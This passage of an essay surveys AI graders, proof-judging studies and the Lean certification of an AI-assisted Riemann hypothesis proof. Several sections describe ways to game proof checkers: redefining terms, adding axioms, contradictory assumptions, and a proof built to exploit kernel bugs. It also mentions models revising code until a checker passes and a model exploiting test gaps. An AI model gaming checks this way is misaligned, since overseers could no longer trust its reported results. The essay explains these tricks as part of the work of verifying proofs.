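Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well raised marks by about 7 percentage points and made the graders less consistent. They could still separate good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out for themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer, the differences between authors' marks shrank to about a third of their original size. According to Lin, grading without the official answer means having to answer the question oneself. More reasoning effort brought marks closer to those given with the full rubric.

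Three of the 12 questions were writing tasks with no official answer to remove, so the finding about answer keys depends on the other nine. Whatever guidance the graders had, they gave all the essays almost the same marks. Without human marks, Lin couldn't tell whether the essays were equally good or the graders were unable to judge prose.

### How far the result carries

Lin's title claims more than the experiment shows. The same models wrote and graded the answers, so there was little or no skill gap, and the best model already averaged 93%, which left little room to test a stronger one. The lack of human marks is a problem for the other questions too, because the ICC counts a mistake that all the graders share as a real difference between answers. The graders gave the official answers 99% on average, but the key they graded against contained those same answers.

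Someone also has to write the answer key. Exam boards can do this because they choose questions they know how to answer, but nobody else can write a key for a question that only whoever produced the work can answer.

Even with an answer key, some graders are better than others. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested three graders on 4,530 answers about a type of solar cell and calculated the right answers from a database of 45,441 experimental devices. The table shows how well the graders' verdicts matched the truth, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

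| Grader | With answer key | With passages from research papers | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Qwen3-14B wrote all the answers, so Qwen3-8B was the only grader weaker than the model being graded. Even with the answer key, Qwen3-8B accepted 17% of the wrong answers, while Claude Opus 5.5 accepted almost none.

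Claude Opus 5.5 was much stronger than the model that wrote the answers but still graded them poorly without the answer key, so ability wasn't the main problem. Some questions asked for a figure such as the median across many studies, which no grader could check from eight passages. With those passages, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that 20.8% of the answers were right, very close to the true 20.4%, but only because it rejected a third of the right answers and accepted 9% of the wrong ones, and these errors nearly cancelled out.

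The model being graded had answered the questions in six ways, such as by searching papers or querying the database. Without the answer key or passages, both small graders got even the ranking of these methods wrong. They gave their highest scores to the answers the model had written from memory, only 4% of which were right.

### Marking proofs with and without a reference

Mathematical proofs are a better test of ability because a skilled grader can check the reasoning without looking up data. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave AI graders 200 attempts at Olympiad problems, each with a correct proof for comparison. Human experts had marked the same attempts, a check that Lin's study lacked. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts' pass or fail decisions 87.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time at about a hundred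 times the cost. The difference in agreement could easily be due to chance, and a grader that failed every proof would have agreed with the experts 71.5% of the time.

Claude was better at ranking the proofs by quality. Cheap graders also missed errors when they worked together. In a larger set of 1,000 attempts, human experts had rejected about one in seven of the proofs that three cheap graders all passed.

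Without a reference proof, weaker graders fall further behind. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on correct proofs and on flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7% and the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B scored 76.6%. Smaller models accepted more flawed proofs and were less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row. They sometimes repeated a faulty step as if it were valid, or filled a gap in the proof themselves without counting it as an error.

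Human experts still agree with each other more than AI graders agree with them. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 test cases by planting subtle errors in correct proofs. Two experts' marks for these correlated at 0.89, and none of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts that closely. AI graders can also be far too generous. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of university-level proofs, while human experts passed 67.7%.

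Better instructions closed much of the gap in Naik and colleagues' study. One instruction was to repair the proof, then fail it if it had needed more than trivial changes, which made use of the models' habit of filling gaps in proofs. The researchers had each proof graded 12 times, using several kinds of instructions, and accepted it only if it passed at least eight times. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. But they developed the instructions by testing them on proofs that human experts had already marked, so the study can't show whether the method would work on proofs too difficult for those experts.

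## Mathematicians certifying a proof that nobody understands

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude, the company's AI model. No human expert could have checked it by reading it. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code with no comments, and contained around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results that support the main one). There was no accompanying paper. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and nobody else could explain it from beginning to end either. A day later, the communities behind the proof language he had used certified that the proof was correct.

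In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some easily explained ones, lie on a straight line. The function encodes the prime numbers, and his hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

### What the proof checker does

Alpöge's proof is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check it. A small program called the kernel tests every step against fixed logical rules. One rule lets a proof apply a general statement to a particular case. If earlier steps have established that no even number above 2 is prime, and that 10 is an even number above 2, the kernel accepts the conclusion that 10 is not prime. It rejects the same argument about 9, which is also not prime, because 9 is not even. These checks require neither an understanding of primes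 nor an answer key.

Checking a proof, like checking a finished sudoku, takes much less skill than finding the solution. A longer proof takes more computing time but is no harder to check, because each step depends only on the rules and the earlier results it cites. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker checked the whole proof in 28 minutes on a powerful computer, and another in just over three minutes. Alpöge also had a version in ordinary prose, which he didn't publish because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at ten minutes a page would take about 21 years of full-time work, and the reader would surely miss some mistakes.

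Writing proofs in this form used to be the obstacle. Thomas Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Four questions about the code

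Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained how to interpret the claim that a computer has checked a theorem. His post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), sets out four questions to ask, especially when an AI model wrote the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, which human experts check.)

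| Question | Who or what answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people's computers |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two comparison programs |
| Is the proof valid, and not the product of a checker bug? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers |

The first question matters because Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement in the code. Buzzard gives the example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

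Someone would soon notice that mistake, because no valid proof of the statement exists. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and the statement would be trivially true. The kernel would accept a very short proof, and anyone who read only the theorem's name would think it was a new proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

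Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. In words, it states that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. A number theorist can recognise the hypothesis in that sentence, but must also check Mathlib's definition of the zeta function or trust those who have. Another reason for confidence, according to Maier, is that volunteers combined the proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

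Other theorems are much harder to check in this way. Buzzard describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous and very long theorem in algebra. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

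Compiling code means having the computer translate it and report any errors. This takes little expertise but can require a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that Alpöge's code took 21 hours to compile on a high-end machine. Everyone who compiled it for the certification got the same exported proof, a file of raw logical steps. The checkers worked from that file, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere with them.

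Code can compile without proving what its name suggests. An author could redefine a term so that "RiemannHypothesis" means something easier, or add the hypothesis itself as an axiom, a statement Lean accepts without proof. Rute (2025) had warned of a simpler trick, giving a theorem contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. To rule out such problems, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two programs confirmed that this statement was identical to the one Alpöge's code proves. Sutherland also found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

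For the last question, people ran the proof through Lean's own kernel and several checkers written by other programmers, and none rejected it. Sutherland's results needed some interpretation, though, because two checkers stopped without a verdict. The versions he ran couldn't handle one kind of definition in the proof, and someone who didn't know this might have thought the checkers had rejected it.

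Only the first question needs people who understand the mathematics, and they need to understand only the statement, not the proof. The other answers come from programs that anyone with a big enough computer can rerun. Being able to rerun them matters because some of the people involved had reasons to want the proof to succeed. Maier points out that the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock market debut. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, used it to repeat the main ones at the University of Waterloo. But both published their results in enough detail for others to repeat the checks without Claude.

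The certification was slightly early, since according to Maier some slower checks were still running the next morning, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for one of them. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a much shorter proof of the same theorems, also made with Claude. Rubinstein reports that the comparison program and all six checkers he used accepted it.

### How "checked in Lean" can mislead

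A grader who skips these questions can mistake the presence of Lean code for evidence that a paper's main theorem is proved. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

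OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main theorem, and the 38 theorems may well be true. Buzzard suspects the company published before some of the code was finished. He has no reason to think the rest would fail his tests, but in many cases nobody had run them yet.

Even when the code proves the right theorem, it may not support the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned Lean code that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the code, but the written proof was still wrong.

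Bastounis and colleagues explain that this happens because the model revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean code for OpenAI's result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. To control one quantity, the written proof needs information about four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the Lean code needs five and so proves a weaker result. In another step, both the formula and its derivation differ. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, and they do not say that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the paper still needs ordinary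 peer review.

Torres (2026) observes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge's proof avoided this problem because it had no written version that could differ from the code. The problem will return as people write explanations of the proof, since Lean's check of the code does not cover them.

### Bugs in the checkers

A kernel checks every step, so an author can't exploit gaps between tests as Wen and colleagues' programming model did. An author can only exploit mistakes in the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, describes such a case. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because it lacked a necessary check. Three days later, another researcher showed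 that the same bug let the kernel accept a proof of a plain contradiction, and so potentially a proof of anything. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report.

A second checker is meant to catch such mistakes, but the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which had a different bug that its developers had just fixed. The disproof was built so that the part the kernel failed to inspect was something the old version of nanoda would accept. If two checkers with unrelated bugs each accepted one false proof in a thousand at random, both would accept only one in a million, but that estimate doesn't apply to a proof built to pass both. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its programmer had adapted the relevant code from the kernel.

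The Riemann proof used a version of Lean that had a bug, so acceptance by Lean's own kernel was not enough to certify the proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, had described the bug in September. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, although he had not seen one try to exploit them without being asked.

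Joachim Breitner responded by creating con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). The proof rules out mistakes in the checker's design, but not in the software that turns its code into a running program. Breitner therefore also used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method.

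This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof. But a false Riemann proof would benefit only if a bug had spoiled con-leche's own proof and left con-leche with a flaw, the Riemann proof happened to exploit that flaw, and nanoda and the other checkers also missed the problem. That is far less likely than a referee overlooking a mistake in a long paper.

### What the certificate leaves out

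A proof checker can pass or fail a proof, but it can't rank two valid proofs or judge whether a theorem was worth proving. Sernau's compact version has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and Jay reports that an ordinary computer can build it in one or two hours. It would fill about 1,300 pages as prose, based on the ratio of code to prose in Alpöge's version. Any mathematician would call it a huge improvement on the original, but a checker passes both.

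Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Hales writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". By that standard, the certificate provides most of what anyone could want. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematicians who rely on them now know that the assumption is true, even if they never learn why.

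In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) describes a widespread feeling that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal, human understanding. Until recently, anyone who proved a major theorem had almost certainly understood something new. AI has weakened this link between proof and understanding, much as it weakened the link between fluent writing and good content in the Karlsruhe exams. Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for explanations that show where an idea comes from, as mathematicians have long given credit for proofs.

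In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof must be shareable, intelligible and a source of insight. By that definition, Alpöge's code was not a proof. This seems to be mostly a dispute about a word, since the hypothesis is true whatever we call the code. But they are right that the code alone gives other mathematicians very little to build on.

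In a September post about the Navier-Stokes problem, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argued that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so much of the benefit of solving it would have come from what people learned along the way. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them, with the Riemann proof last.

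Mathematicians can still come to understand a proof later. A month earlier, AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same zeros. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had already come to understand that proof.

Another objection is that trusting Lean is a matter of faith. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results checked in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he has not convinced himself that they are true. His description fits most people, who will never run the checks and couldn't assess Mathlib's definitions. Still, they are in a better position than Goldman's novice, because anyone who doubts Sutherland's result can download the proof and run it through a different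 checker.

A proof can be readable and still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after the draft appeared, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems.

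Several people are trying to make Alpöge's proof readable. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and links each step to the code. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide in the style of traditional number theory. The second version still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove.
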